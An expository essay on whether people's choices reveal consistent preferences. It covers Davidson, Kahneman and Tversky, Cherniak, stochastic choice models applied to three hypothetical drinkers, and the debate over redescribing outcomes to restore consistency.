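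Davidson thought nothing forces us to pick one of these answers. The principles of measurement, taken together, are part of our idea of a rigid object with a length. Similarly, he held that consistency is part of our idea of having preferences. He could not say what evidence should convince us that a man had circular preferences rather than having just changed his mind.

The comparison with length makes it plausible that anyone with a ranking must be transitive about the things she ranks, but it gives no reason to think that a given person has a ranking. If one rod kept measuring longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would eventually decide that the rods were made of something stretchy and stop looking for their true lengths. We could similarly decide that Ben has no true ranking to look for, or that Tversky's employer has none, since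 her preferences form a cycle because she follows her rule.

Taken literally, the comparison is also too strict. A single real circle among the rods would invalidate the whole scale. In a late essay that Lee quotes, Davidson says the same of preferences, writing that if transitivity fails in even one case, the entire theory is false. In his earlier work he required only "a large degree" of consistency. The strict standard would imply that hardly anyone has preferences, since most people probably contradict themselves somewhere. The looser standard is more believable, but it doesn't specify how much consistency is enough.

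### Systematic violations

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found violations that are hard to dismiss as slips. In Jerusalem they offered people two choices.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $400 for certain | 1 in 2 chance of $1,000 |
| Choice 2 | 1 in 5 chance of $400 | 1 in 10 chance of $1,000 |

Almost everyone took the safer option in choice 1 and the riskier one in choice 2. If winning nothing has utility 0, choice 1 implies that u($400) is more than half of u($1,000). Choice 2 implies that one tenth of u($1,000) is more than one fifth of u($400), so u($400) is less than half of u($1,000), and no assignment of utilities fits both choices. Slips would vary from person to person, but almost everyone gave the same pair of answers.

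Lee also reports that people often reverse their preference between gambles when an experimenter describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. Lee adds that people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, and that experimenters can use this to produce intransitive preferences. Lee argues that Davidson and Suppes would have missed such reversals because their method counted someone as indifferent if they chose first one gamble and then the other. Kahneman and Tversky could see them because they assumed that people believed the probabilities they read in the question, an assumption Davidson and Suppes had thought questionable.

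Davidson doubted that experiments like these refute decision theory. He thought it at least as plausible to assume that the theory is true and treat the experiments as tests of whether the experimenter has a good criterion of preference. Perhaps, as Tversky himself suggested, winning nothing is worse for someone who has just turned down a certain $400. But if an observer can always save the theory by redescribing the outcomes, its success is no evidence that people are rational.

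Davidson has a better defence. The answers Kahneman and Tversky reported are inconsistent only on the assumption that participants understood the questions, preferred more money to less, and were choosing the options they named. The experiments therefore refute the claim that people always follow decision theory, but not the claim that we can recognise irrationality only in people who make sense most of the time. The fame of these results may also make people seem to go wrong more often than they do. Lee cites a finding that articles on good and bad judgement appeared at similar rates, but researchers cited those on bad judgement six times as often.

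Lee proposes treating rationality as a Galilean idealisation, a deliberate simplification that a scientist knows to be false. Newton assumed that the sun was at rest when he derived Kepler's laws, though the earth's attraction moves the sun slightly. Likewise, a psychologist can begin by assuming that people are rational and drop the parts of that assumption that the evidence contradicts. Lee thinks that Davidson and Suppes worked this way in the 1950s, and that Davidson was wrong to turn a useful assumption into a necessary one.

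She takes the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who suggested analysing a stock exchange panic by first working out what investors would have done without it, and then using the panic to explain the difference. Davidson could object that an investor's preferences are not like the sun, because once we stop assuming consistency we no longer know what we are describing. That objection would be fair if Lee had to drop the whole assumption at once, but she needs only to drop it a piece at a time, as Kahneman and Tversky did.

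Even so, a gap between the model and the behaviour need not be an error. An investor who sold at a terrible price made a mistake if he wanted to make money, but he may have needed cash that afternoon. Lee gives a similar example from psychology, where people who seem to answer a question badly have sometimes understood it in a sensible way the experimenter did not intend. Experimenters have therefore begun to check how participants interpret their questions. Lee's approach helps observers find possible errors, but they need other evidence to tell which of them are actual errors.

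### How much rationality is enough

Daniel Dennett set the standard of rationality at perfection, and asked what would guide our choice of a standard if we accepted less. In his terms, we take the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We can also predict its behaviour from its design or its physics. Dennett held that the more irrationality we find in something, the less reason we have to attribute any beliefs to it, and that we have to explain its actual behaviour by its design or physics instead.

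Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, answers that no finite creature can be perfectly rational. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, may follow from the axioms of arithmetic. Many mathematicians want to know whether it does but have failed to find out. A perfectly rational agent who wanted to know would already have worked it out. Yet nobody concludes that the mathematicians don't believe the axioms. It would also be foolish for them to attempt every useful inference, since they have other things to do.

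At the other extreme, we could require no rationality at all, and say that a person believes whatever she would agree to. But then we couldn't use her beliefs to predict what she will do. Cherniak illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to find a hidden photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". The woman who hid it runs to save it, as Holmes expected. He could predict this only because people usually do something sensible given what they believe and want.

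Cherniak concludes that we must be using a standard in between. An action is apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's own beliefs, it would tend to satisfy her desires. To have a given set of beliefs and desires, she must attempt some, but not necessarily all, apparently appropriate actions. She must also make some of the useful inferences from her beliefs and remove some of the contradictions among them.

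He adds that an agent must not do too many things that are inappropriate to its beliefs and desires. This condition excludes random behaviour, since a creature that acts at random will, given enough time, do something appropriate to any set of beliefs and desires. The coin in the true-or-false exam fails this condition, even if it happens to score well.

To answer Dennett's question about where to draw the line, Cherniak points to psychology. Some inferences are much harder than others, and people don't have all their beliefs in mind at once. A man may believe that his landlord gets angry when he plays the trumpet, and also believe that he is playing the trumpet. Something is badly wrong if he has both beliefs in mind and still doesn't expect an angry landlord, but he has only been thoughtless if he never puts them together. The same limits on memory can make people's preferences intransitive,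 since they may compare different options on different occasions and never notice the conflict. Cherniak thinks Davidson was wrong to treat intransitive preferences as impossible, because they are often the best explanation of what people do and say.

Cherniak admits that his conditions are vague. They are also only necessary, so meeting them may not be enough to have beliefs. Still, they improve on "mostly rational", which is hard to take literally because any set of beliefs has infinitely many consequences and nobody draws most of them. Cherniak requires only that a person draw enough of the consequences that are easy to draw and useful to her. If step 3 requires no more than this, people can meet it while making many errors, including systematic ones.

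### Creatures that can't talk

Davidson also believed that only creatures with language have beliefs. He argued that a creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief, and therefore of being wrong, and that this concept comes from interpreting speech. If he was right, a dog that waits at the door for an owner who has gone abroad isn't mistaken about anything.

Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, is not persuaded that having beliefs requires a concept of truth. We say that a dog expects its owner, or that a monkey reaches for a stick because it thinks it can get a banana with it, and Suppes sees no theory good enough to make us stop saying such things. Children are a harder case for Davidson. Suppes argues that they form beliefs about what they can safely try as they learn to crawl. At around 22 months they produce single words, and even at three they seem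 to have no general concept of truth. If beliefs required such a concept, it would be hard to see how children ever came to have beliefs.

Davidson and Suppes also disagreed about whether experiments on choice depend on language. Davidson imagined a man who takes an apple when offered an apple and a pear. The man may prefer apples, red things, or whatever is on his left. Suppes replied that this is an ordinary problem of experimental design, which physicists also face when they rule out other causes of a particle's movement. An experimenter can move the apple to the right or use a green one. Davidson conceded that repeated tests make some explanations more plausible, but said we still need to know what the man counts as the same choice. Suppes has the stronger argument about simple preferences, since researchers have learned a good deal about which foods and sugar solutions animals prefer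 without using language. Language matters more for fine distinctions, such as whether a man wants the largest apple or the best one when the same apple is both.

Davidson can drop his claim about language and keep all five steps. A dog that fetches its lead, waits by the door and gets excited at the sound of a key behaves coherently enough for us to say what it expects, and therefore when it is wrong.

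### The divided mind and the typical person

In the 1980s Davidson tried to make more room for irrationality by dividing the mind into parts. Suppose a man has good evidence that his firm is failing, and believes it. The thought is painful, so he also persuades himself that the firm is sound, and he keeps investing. Davidson proposed that the conflicting beliefs can belong to partly independent structures in the man's mind, each more consistent than the man as a whole. He can hold both beliefs, but he can't consciously attend to the contradiction.

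Lee finds the idea somewhat ad hoc. To explain the findings of Kahneman and Tversky, Davidson would have to attribute each reversal to a conflict between parts of the mind, and he never worked this out. In his later writings he mostly restated his view that thought must be rational. Cherniak's point about memory explains many of the same cases more simply, since beliefs that a person doesn't recall together can easily conflict.

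Dividing an agent's mind into parts can also leave us with no errors to attribute. Suppose one part of Ben likes tea best, another likes coffee best and a third likes juice best. We could then assign each of his choices to a part that favoured it, and none of the choices would be a mistake. To say that Ben made a mistake, we would need some reason to treat one part's preferences as his, or to say that he should have brought the parts into agreement.

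David Lewis, an American philosopher who also wrote about interpreting people, allowed individuals to be much more irrational. He thought an interpreter should attribute to a person the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable given that person's life history. The interpreter should therefore attribute false beliefs to someone whose evidence is misleading. Lewis also restricted which desires an interpreter may attribute, because otherwise almost any behaviour could be made to look sensible.

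Lewis identifies beliefs and desires by what they typically do in creatures of a given kind. A brain state can therefore be a desire for tea even if it never leads the person to tea, as long as states of that sort usually lead people to it. On this view, the woman with damaged nerves wants tea whether or not her behaviour makes sense. Lewis requires a fair amount of rationality from people in general but not from each person, so one person could be wrong most of the time as long as others like her are not.

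## Slips, changing tastes and deliberate randomness

Lewis's view allows one person to be wrong most of the time, but it gives an observer no way to count her errors when her choices vary. Economists and psychologists count them with a noise model, a rule that gives the probability of each choice, including those that miss the objective. Four such models are common. They give very different counts for the three people who chose between tea, coffee and juice, and under two of the models none of the three made a mistake.

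### Trembles and near ties

A tremble is a fixed chance of picking wrongly. The person has one ranking, and whenever she chooses between two options there is a chance r that she takes the one she likes less:

P(she takes the option she likes more) = 1 − r

Every choice against her ranking is then an error. The natural estimate of r is the share of choices that contradict the best-fitting ranking. For Anna that ranking is tea, coffee, juice, and 5 of her 30 choices contradict it, so r is about 17 per cent. With a tremble of that size, she would take the higher-ranked drink 83 per cent of the time in every pair. She took it 80, 80 and 90 per cent of the time in the three pairs, which is close.

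Ben is harder to fit. He took tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, each eight times in ten. Each of his three best rankings misses 12 choices, so r is 40 per cent. If his ranking is tea, coffee, juice, he should take tea over juice about six times in ten. He took it twice, and a result that low would happen about once in 80 tries. Clara split every pair evenly, so any ranking misses 15 of her choices and r is 50 per cent. At that rate her ranking has no influence on what she drinks. Regenwetter and colleagues think it reasonable to blame noise when a person is highly consistent, but they find a theory unsatisfying if it needs error rates close to 50 per cent.

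On the tremble model Anna is as likely to slip between tea and juice as between tea and coffee, even if she likes coffee nearly as much as tea and can't stand juice. The logit rule makes errors likelier when the options are close in value:

P(x over y) = exp(u(x)) / (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y)))

If we write v(x) for exp(u(x)), this becomes v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)), known as the Luce rule. A person chooses each option with probability proportional to its weight, v. The size of the utilities now matters as well as their order, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 no longer give the same choice probabilities as 100, 7 and 0.

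Anna chose tea over coffee at odds of 4 to 1, and coffee over juice at odds of 4 to 1. Under the Luce rule the odds multiply, so she should choose tea over juice at 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent of the time. She chose it 90 per cent of the time. The fit is good, since someone whose true rate was 94 per cent would choose tea nine times or fewer in ten about 45 per cent of the time. Her five misses are still errors, but they are no longer equally bad, and the worst is the one time she chose juice over tea.

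Ben made twelve errors under the tremble model but none under the logit rule. He chose each drink 10 of the 20 times it was offered, so the best estimate under the logit rule gives all three the same weight, as it does for Clara. Someone who values three drinks equally can't choose the wrong one. Neither model fits Ben well. If he really valued the drinks equally, three splits at least as lopsided as eight to two would occur in only about one in 760 records.

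There is good evidence that people go wrong more often when options are close. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, point out that this also happens when people judge which of two lines is longer or which of two lights is brighter. Length and brightness can be measured, so these are errors by a standard outside the person. This gives some support to treating Anna's odd choices as misjudgements of how much she would like each drink, although no such measurement can confirm her ranking.

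The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, offers a mechanism. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, write it as follows for two options p and q:

X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u(p) − u(q)) + ε(t)

X is the evidence so far in favour of p, and it starts at zero. At each moment the person adds a small amount that reflects the true difference in value, scaled by α, plus a random disturbance ε. She chooses p when X rises above a threshold b, and q when it falls below −b. If the options are far apart in value, X tends to move quickly towards the correct threshold. If they are close, the random disturbances affect X's path more, so she takes longer and is more likely to choose the wrong option.

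Such an error may be unavoidable. *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* presents the hypothesis that the brain represents information imprecisely because its resources are limited, and that some well-known biases may be optimal given that imprecision. If so, Anna would still have missed the drink she likes best, but she would have had no better way of choosing, much as a good chess player can miss a move that only a computer could find.

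### A different ranking each time

In the random-preference model, a person has a complete ranking of the options whenever she chooses, but the ranking can change from one occasion to the next, perhaps because her mood differs or she has learned something.

P(x over y) = the total probability of all the rankings that put x above y

An agent makes no errors on this model, because she always takes the option she ranks highest at the time. Suppose Anna's ranking is tea, coffee, juice on 60 per cent of occasions and tea, juice, coffee on 20 per cent. On another 10 per cent it is coffee, tea, juice, and on the remaining 10 per cent coffee, juice, tea. These rankings reproduce her record exactly. Clara's record fits someone whose ranking is tea, coffee, juice half the time and the reverse the other half.

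No mixture of rankings reproduces Ben's record. Consider three statements: tea is above coffee, coffee is above juice, and juice is above tea.

1. A strict ranking can make at most two of them true, since all three together would form a circle.
2. So the average number of true statements, over whatever rankings Ben has, is at most 2, and that average is the sum of the three frequencies with which he chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea.

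Ben's frequencies sum to 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4. The student's adviser who always picked the nearest meeting place had three frequencies of two in three. These sum to 2, the highest total that changing rankings can produce for a circle.

Ten choices a pair is a small sample, though. If Ben's true frequencies were two in three, like the adviser's, he would still make 24 or more cyclic choices out of 30 about 8 per cent of the time. If he kept the same proportions over twenty choices a pair, the chance of such a result would fall below 2 per cent. His record is therefore a reason, but not a strong one, to doubt that changing rankings explain his choices.

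Majorities can also mislead in the other direction, by forming a ranking when the choices behind them did not all come from rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser, who picks the alumni center over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70 per cent of the time. His majority choices rank the alumni center first, the library second and the coffee shop third. But his cyclic frequencies are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which sum to 2.1. If he always went to the nearest place, he would have to pick the alumni center over the coffee shop at least 80 per cent of the time, wherever he was on each occasion. Davidson and Carlsmith took each person's usual choice as her real preference, so the ranking they found did not establish that she had chosen from a ranking every time.

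### Tversky's gambles

Tversky tried to produce circular preferences in the laboratory. He used five gambles, running from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. At each step the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by one twenty-fourth. He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as black sectors on a disc, to make neighbouring chances hard to compare. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the gambles were far apart. His imaginary employer applied the same rule to IQ scores.

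Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with other gambles mixed in so they would not remember their earlier answers. Six of the eight had circles in their majority choices, all in the direction he expected, and he judged the violations statistically significant for five. The first participant, for example, took each gamble over its lower-paying neighbour between 75 and 85 per cent of the time, but took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 per cent of the time.

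Another participant explained afterwards that he had chosen the higher payoff when the gambles differed little and the higher probability when they differed a lot. He did not think this would lead to intransitive choices, but he wasn't sure. If that is how he chose, his intransitive choices came from following a rule and were not slips.

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data to test whether the participants could instead have had a different ranking each time. With five gambles there are 20 cyclic sums to check, none of which may exceed 2. The first participant exceeded the limit in six of them, but his largest sum was 2.15, and sampling error could easily account for all six (p = 0.34). Only one of the eight participants departed significantly from the model, and Tversky had selected all eight because they seemed prone to circles. Regenwetter and colleagues add that Iverson and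 Falmagne had already found a fault in the original statistics in 1985 and, using the correct test, found only one of Tversky's majority circles significant. In the following decades more than 600 works cited Tversky's paper, but fewer than 25 cited the correction.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois, using three sets of gambles: Tversky's own, with the prizes raised to 2007 prices; one in which every gamble was worth $8.80 on average; and one with prizes such as film rentals and paperback books. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in a set and played one of the chosen gambles for real. Of the 54 records, one for each student and set, two departed significantly from the random-preference model, and both came from the same student. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, one would expect two or three such departures by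 chance.

These results undermine the claim that people's preferences are commonly circular, but they are weaker evidence that people have a ranking each time they choose. The participant who described his rule to Tversky passed the test comfortably (p = 0.25), even though that rule produces circular preferences. To estimate how often their test would detect a failure, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of frequencies that no mixture of rankings could produce, and the test rejected 76.6 per cent of them. But they drew those sets evenly from all the possibilities, so the figure doesn't show how often the test would detect someone who follows Tversky's rule most of the time and sometimes slips. They concede that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

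Later attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern have mostly failed, according to *Risky decision making*, which also notes that people might both change their rankings and make errors. Circles do seem to occur with other gambles. For example, suppose three gambles each have three equally likely prizes: $2, $4 or $9; $1, $6 or $8; and $3, $5 or $7. The first pays more than the second five times in nine, the second pays more than the third five times in nine, and the third pays more than the first five times in nine. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will choose in a circle without slipping. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this principle and found that a circle could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations that combine transitive preferences with chance.

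### Wanting the mixture

Variation may also be what the person is after. On the deliberate-randomisation model she chooses a mixture, taking x with probability λ and y otherwise, and she sets λ so as to maximise

V(λx + (1 − λ)y)

where V is the value she places on the mixture as a whole. In expected utility theory this value is just the average λV(x) + (1 − λ)V(y), so a mixture can never be better than the better of the two options. Wanting one requires a different kind of valuation.

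Agranov and Ortoleva describe a cautious person who has several ways of valuing an option and goes by the lowest value. Suppose Clara can't decide between two ways of valuing her drinks. By one, tea is worth $3 and coffee $1, and by the other, tea is worth $1 and coffee $3. Her lowest value for each drink is $1, but a coin toss between them is worth $2 by either valuation, so she prefers the toss to either drink. Her five teas and five coffees then contain no mistakes, but it would have been a mistake to settle on tea.

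A taste for mixtures can also explain Ben's choices. He only has to prefer an eight-to-two mixture of tea and coffee to every other mixture of the two, and do the same with the other pairs. These preferences don't conflict, because each mixture is available in only one pair. But some taste of this kind would fit almost any frequencies in the three pairs, so fitting Ben's doesn't count in the explanation's favor.

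Adding options to a menu can test the changing-tastes model. If a person's ranking changes from one choice to the next, adding juice to a menu of tea and coffee can never make her more likely to choose tea, because tea must now outrank juice as well as coffee. In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2019) prove that options can complement one another in their model of deliberate randomisation, so this rule must fail for some menus. In Osborne and Rubinstein's survey, more people chose camera B when a worse camera was added to the menu. Changing tastes can't explain that, but there is also no sign that the respondents wanted a mixture of cameras.

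Agranov and Ortoleva looked for deliberate randomisation more directly, by asking the same question several times in a row. They gave 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, choices between lotteries, each with four equally likely prizes. In one question, one lottery paid 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens and the other paid 32, 45, 45 or 56, with a token worth five cents. The students first answered ten questions, each repeated at long intervals without warning. Later they answered seven of these questions three times in a row, knowing that each would be repeated. Only one of all the answers counted for payment, so nobody could collect a mix of lotteries by switching.

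When the repetitions were far apart, 90 per cent of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. When the repetitions came in a row, 71 per cent did. They switched almost only on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. The median student took 7 seconds over the first of three successive answers to a hard question and 2 seconds over each of the others, which is about long enough to move the mouse. Agranov and Ortoleva also let the students pay one token to have the computer toss a coin between the two lotteries, and 29 per cent did so at least once. The coders agreed on the reasons that 52 students later gave for switching between successive repetitions. Of these students, 41 said they had switched on purpose, six said they had changed their minds, and none called it a mistake.

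So most of these students were not slipping. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a person's tastes could change from one repetition to the next, but it is hard to see why she would then pay for a coin flip. If she knew what she wanted at that moment, the flip could only cost her money.

They may still have been making another kind of mistake. One student wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". But when only one answer counts, switching gives her an average of the chances the two lotteries offer, which can't be higher than the better of the two. She carried out her plan perfectly, but she chose it because of a false belief. Others wanted to hedge, which involves no false belief but conflicts with expected utility theory. Whether hedging was an error depends on whether that theory applies to them as a standard.

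### How much variation people want

The experiment established that some people want to randomise, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that this mostly doesn't explain the ordinary inconsistency that researchers had been recording since Tversky. Agranov and Ortoleva had concluded that differences in value predicted switching poorly once they allowed for difficulty. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that the average winnings from the two lotteries differed by less than 8 tokens in every hard question and by at least 15 in every easy one. With no questions in between, the hard questions were simply those where the lotteries were close in value, so allowing for difficulty largely meant allowing for value too.

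Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran an experiment with 103 students at the University of Zurich. Each student was shown 37 pairs of lotteries and chose between the two lotteries in each pair four times, at scattered intervals. The experimenters used 20 other pairs to estimate each student's utility function, so that they weren't explaining inconsistent choices with utilities inferred from those same choices. Nearly every student was inconsistent on at least one pair, but in 81 per cent of cases a student gave the same answer all four times. Inconsistency was most common where the estimated utilities of the two lotteries were close.

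They then asked the students directly what mixture they would like. For each pair of lotteries, a student could pick an urn with four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries, in any proportion from four-nil to nil-four. The students chose a mixture of both lotteries in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. If their earlier inconsistency had been an attempt to get that mixture, the proportions in their earlier choices should have matched those in the urn, but they did so in only 15 per cent of those cases.

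Exact agreement in every case can't be expected, because a student who tossed a fair coin in her head four times would get two of each only three times in eight. If students randomised by independent tosses like these, about 40 per cent of the cases should match, but only 15 per cent did. In 337 cases a student asked for two balls of each kind, and in 181 of them she had earlier chosen the same lottery all four times. Independent coin tosses would have produced about 42 such cases. The students seem to have randomised much less in their repeated choices than they said they wanted to.

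In a later experiment with 221 participants, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offered a coin toss that cost money. Participants took it 4.5 per cent of the time, and 165 of them never did.

The evidence on how common the desire to randomise is remains mixed. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) kept one option fixed, varied the other from row to row, and let people randomise in any row. Most people did so in most rows, over a range of values too wide to count as near-indifference. In the experiment reported in *Motivating Mixtures*, however, ordinary stochastic choice explained most mixing and a real taste for mixtures explained little of it. The difference may lie partly in the tasks. Listing "randomise" as an option gives people a reason to consider it, which Anna doesn't have at the drinks machine.

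### The same frequencies with and without errors

The four models give the following counts for the three people's 30 choices.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tremble | 5 errors | 12 errors, poor fit | 15 errors by any ranking |
| Logit | 5 errors | no errors, poor fit | no errors |
| Random preference | no errors | no errors, doubtful fit | no errors |
| Deliberate randomisation | no errors | no errors | no errors |

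Ben's choice frequencies are evidence against a single ranking with trembles, against equal values with logit noise and, more weakly, against changing rankings. All four models fit Anna's choices, so whether she made five mistakes or none depends entirely on which model the observer adopts.

More choices of the same kind would not necessarily help. Under the Luce rule, Anna's weights for tea, coffee and juice are 16, 4 and 1. Now suppose that she never errs but draws a new ranking each time she chooses. She draws the top drink in her ranking with probability in proportion to the weights, and then draws the second from the remaining two in the same way. Her ranking will be tea, coffee, juice about 61 per cent of the time. She will choose tea over coffee 80 per cent of the time, coffee over juice 80 per cent and tea over juice 94 per cent. These probabilities are the same as under the Luce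 rule, and they also match when she chooses from all three drinks. A record of how often she chose each drink therefore could not show whether she has a fixed ranking and makes mistakes or has changing tastes and makes none.

The difficulty also affects tests of rationality on whole populations. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) notes that when choices vary, one can't test expected utility theory without restrictions on the variation or a model of it. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) assembles 323 experiments that compared what people chose with how they valued the options separately. Researchers have often taken disagreement between the two as a sign of unstable preferences. Once one allows for noise, the choices look largely consistent with stable ones. But stable preferences with noise can fit many different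 results. If we plot the share of people who choose the safer option against the share who value it more highly, they could produce half of all the possible points, even under the paper's strongest assumptions.

The timing of choices can sometimes distinguish a change of taste from an error. A taste that lasts all morning should affect every choice made that morning, whereas a slip of the finger at nine o'clock has no bearing on what Anna picks at ten. If Anna's five odd choices all fell on hot afternoons, an observer would have good reason to stop calling them mistakes. If they followed no pattern, slips would be more plausible, but so would whims that each lasted for only one choice.

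## Restoring consistency by changing the assumed objective

A tremble or a logit rule keeps the list of options fixed and changes how a ranking leads to a choice. An observer can also change the list. Ben may have been choosing between outcomes that differ in some way the table leaves out, rather than simply between tea, coffee and juice. If the observer describes those outcomes more finely, the choices may no longer conflict, and the apparent mistakes disappear. Some philosophers call this redescription, others reindividuation. It is often right to do this, but an observer who may divide outcomes as finely as he likes can make any behaviour consistent.

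### The last apple and the trip to Rome

Sen imagined a guest at a dinner table. If one apple remains in the fruit basket, she takes nothing, but if two remain, she takes one. Her choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because an apple she doesn't take affects whether she takes the other. Anyone who knows about table manners can see that she likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. For similar reasons, she might take the smaller of two remaining apples but a large one from a full basket.

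To restore consistency, the observer distinguishes taking the last apple from taking an apple when another remains. The guest then has an ordinary ranking, preferring to take an apple when another remains over taking none, and to take none over taking the last one.

Manners can also produce a circle like Ben's, as in this version of a case from *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018). A friend offers you two desserts and keeps the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But if she offers you the big apple and the small one, you politely take the small one.

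Mamou's main example comes from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice stays at home when the alternative is a trip to Rome. He goes to Rome when the alternative is mountaineering, and he goes mountaineering when the alternative is staying at home. He explains that he would look like a coward if he turned down the mountains to stay at home, whereas choosing Rome over the mountains makes him look cultured. The observer can therefore split staying at home into two outcomes and rank four things:

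1. staying at home when Rome was on offer
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home when mountaineering was on offer

All three of Maurice's choices fit this ranking. The observer also has some reason to think Maurice has it, because Maurice has said what he cares about and many people care about the same thing.

### Ben's drinks described more finely

Each of the three rankings that best fit Ben's 30 choices conflicts with 12 of them. If the observer instead describes each drink together with the one Ben refused, there are six outcomes rather than three.

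| Pair on offer | What Ben chose eight times | What Ben chose twice |
|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | tea instead of coffee | coffee instead of tea |
| Coffee or juice | coffee instead of juice | juice instead of coffee |
| Tea or juice | juice instead of tea | tea instead of juice |

The observer can rank the three outcomes in the middle column above the three on the right. Ben then misses only twice in each pair, which makes 6 misses instead of 12.

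This improvement is no evidence that Ben has an objective, because some ranking of the six new outcomes would fit whatever majority choices he made. Transitivity applies only when someone compares a with b, b with c, and a with c, but each of the six outcomes occurs in just one comparison. Independence of irrelevant alternatives doesn't apply either. If Ben chose from a menu of all three drinks, he would get something like "tea instead of coffee or juice", which is on no other menu. His majority choices in the three pairs could have formed eight patterns. Six of them fit some ranking of the three drinks, while all eight fit some ranking of the new outcomes.

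Splitting one drink would have been enough, as it was for Maurice. The observer could rank juice instead of tea first, then tea, then coffee, then juice instead of coffee. Splitting tea or coffee instead would work equally well. Each version implies that Ben cares about something different, but they all leave the same six misses. The observer can remove those too by adding the date and time. "Coffee instead of tea at 9.15 on Tuesday" happens only once, so no other choice can conflict with it.

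### An objective for every action

If redescription would fit Ben's choices whatever they were, it would fit anyone's. This leads to the vacuity objection that any behaviour maximises some objective, even if only one that rewards whatever the agent did. We would then learn nothing about a person from the claim that she maximises an objective, and she could never make a mistake.

The economist Ludwig von Mises accepted a view close to this. In *Human Action* he argued that no action is irrational. If a man prefers a to b, then b to c, then c to a, he has chosen at three different times, and all we can conclude is that his values changed. Mises called the scale of values "nothing but a constructed tool of thought", which we derive from actions and so can't use to judge them. He also rejected yesterday's plans as a standard for today's actions. On this view, the person in Amaya's example who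 planned to have a milkshake but went to the salad bar out of habit made no mistake, because at noon she was aiming for salad.

Mises then considered a man who acts inconsistently just to prove that irrational action is possible. He replied that this man has an unusual goal, refuting a theorem, and has chosen an unsuitable means to it. Choosing an unsuitable means is a mistake, which Mises could accept because he denied only that action can be irrational. But he could identify the mistake only by assuming that the man had a single goal throughout his odd choices, and he had just said we can't use that kind of standard. If he had judged each action only by its own aim, he would have had to say that the man wanted to behave oddly and succeeded every time.

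Mises also gave a more persuasive example, in which a political party promises high prices to producers and low prices to consumers. The programme contradicts itself, but making both promises is consistent if the party wants both groups to vote for it. We have plenty of other evidence that parties want votes.

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper treats the vacuity as a defect. She argues that the consistency conditions restrict a person's preferences at one moment, but people make choices one after another. An observer can therefore interpret any violation as a change of preference, and even a momentary lapse as a momentary change of taste, which makes the conditions "vacuously inviolable". Most of her criticism concerns the theory's scope. She objects to it as an explanation of all human action, but not to its use in free-market economics.

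Ben's circle of preferences is not a logical contradiction, as Piper points out. "He prefers juice to tea" does not logically imply that he doesn't also prefer tea to juice. To get a contradiction we have to add a rule about how preferences work, and the observer wants to know whether Ben's preferences follow that rule.

Davidson, writing with J. C. C. McKinsey and Suppes, tried to solve the problem by treating a preference as a disposition to choose, and each choice as evidence of it. A circle of choices would then be evidence of irrational preferences, unless we learned that the person had changed his mind. Piper replies that someone who changes his mind after every choice just has a series of rankings, each rational at the time. This answers Davidson only if nobody repeats the choices. Suppose Ben kept up his circle over hundreds of choices, with the pairs in random order. His tastes would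 have to change to suit whatever pair he was about to see, which isn't how people ordinarily change their minds.

Saying that someone changed their mind is also a substantive claim. Piper imagines a man called Amos, who puts honesty before being entertaining, being entertaining before tact, and tact before honesty. We could say that he changed his mind before the third comparison, but people can't switch between basic values so easily. If Amos had stopped caring so much about honesty, his friends would probably notice, so the claim that he changed his priorities could turn out to be false.

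The vacuity objection also assumes that whatever a person pursues is part of her own objective. Piper's counterexample is that wives traditionally pursued their husbands' ends, sometimes despite strong reservations. An economist who defines preference by choice would say that such a wife must have made those ends her own top priority. Without that definition, we can say that she worked hard for something she didn't much want.

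### Which differences between outcomes count

If only some redescriptions are legitimate, we need a rule to identify them. Broome proposed that an observer should treat outcomes as distinct only when some difference between them could make it rational to prefer one. He also considered letting the observer distinguish outcomes more freely but requiring the agent to be indifferent between them when there is no rational ground for a preference. Under either rule, Maurice's preferences are intransitive again if he has no good reason to care which trip he turned down. Staying at home is then a single outcome under the first rule, and two outcomes he must be indifferent between under the second.

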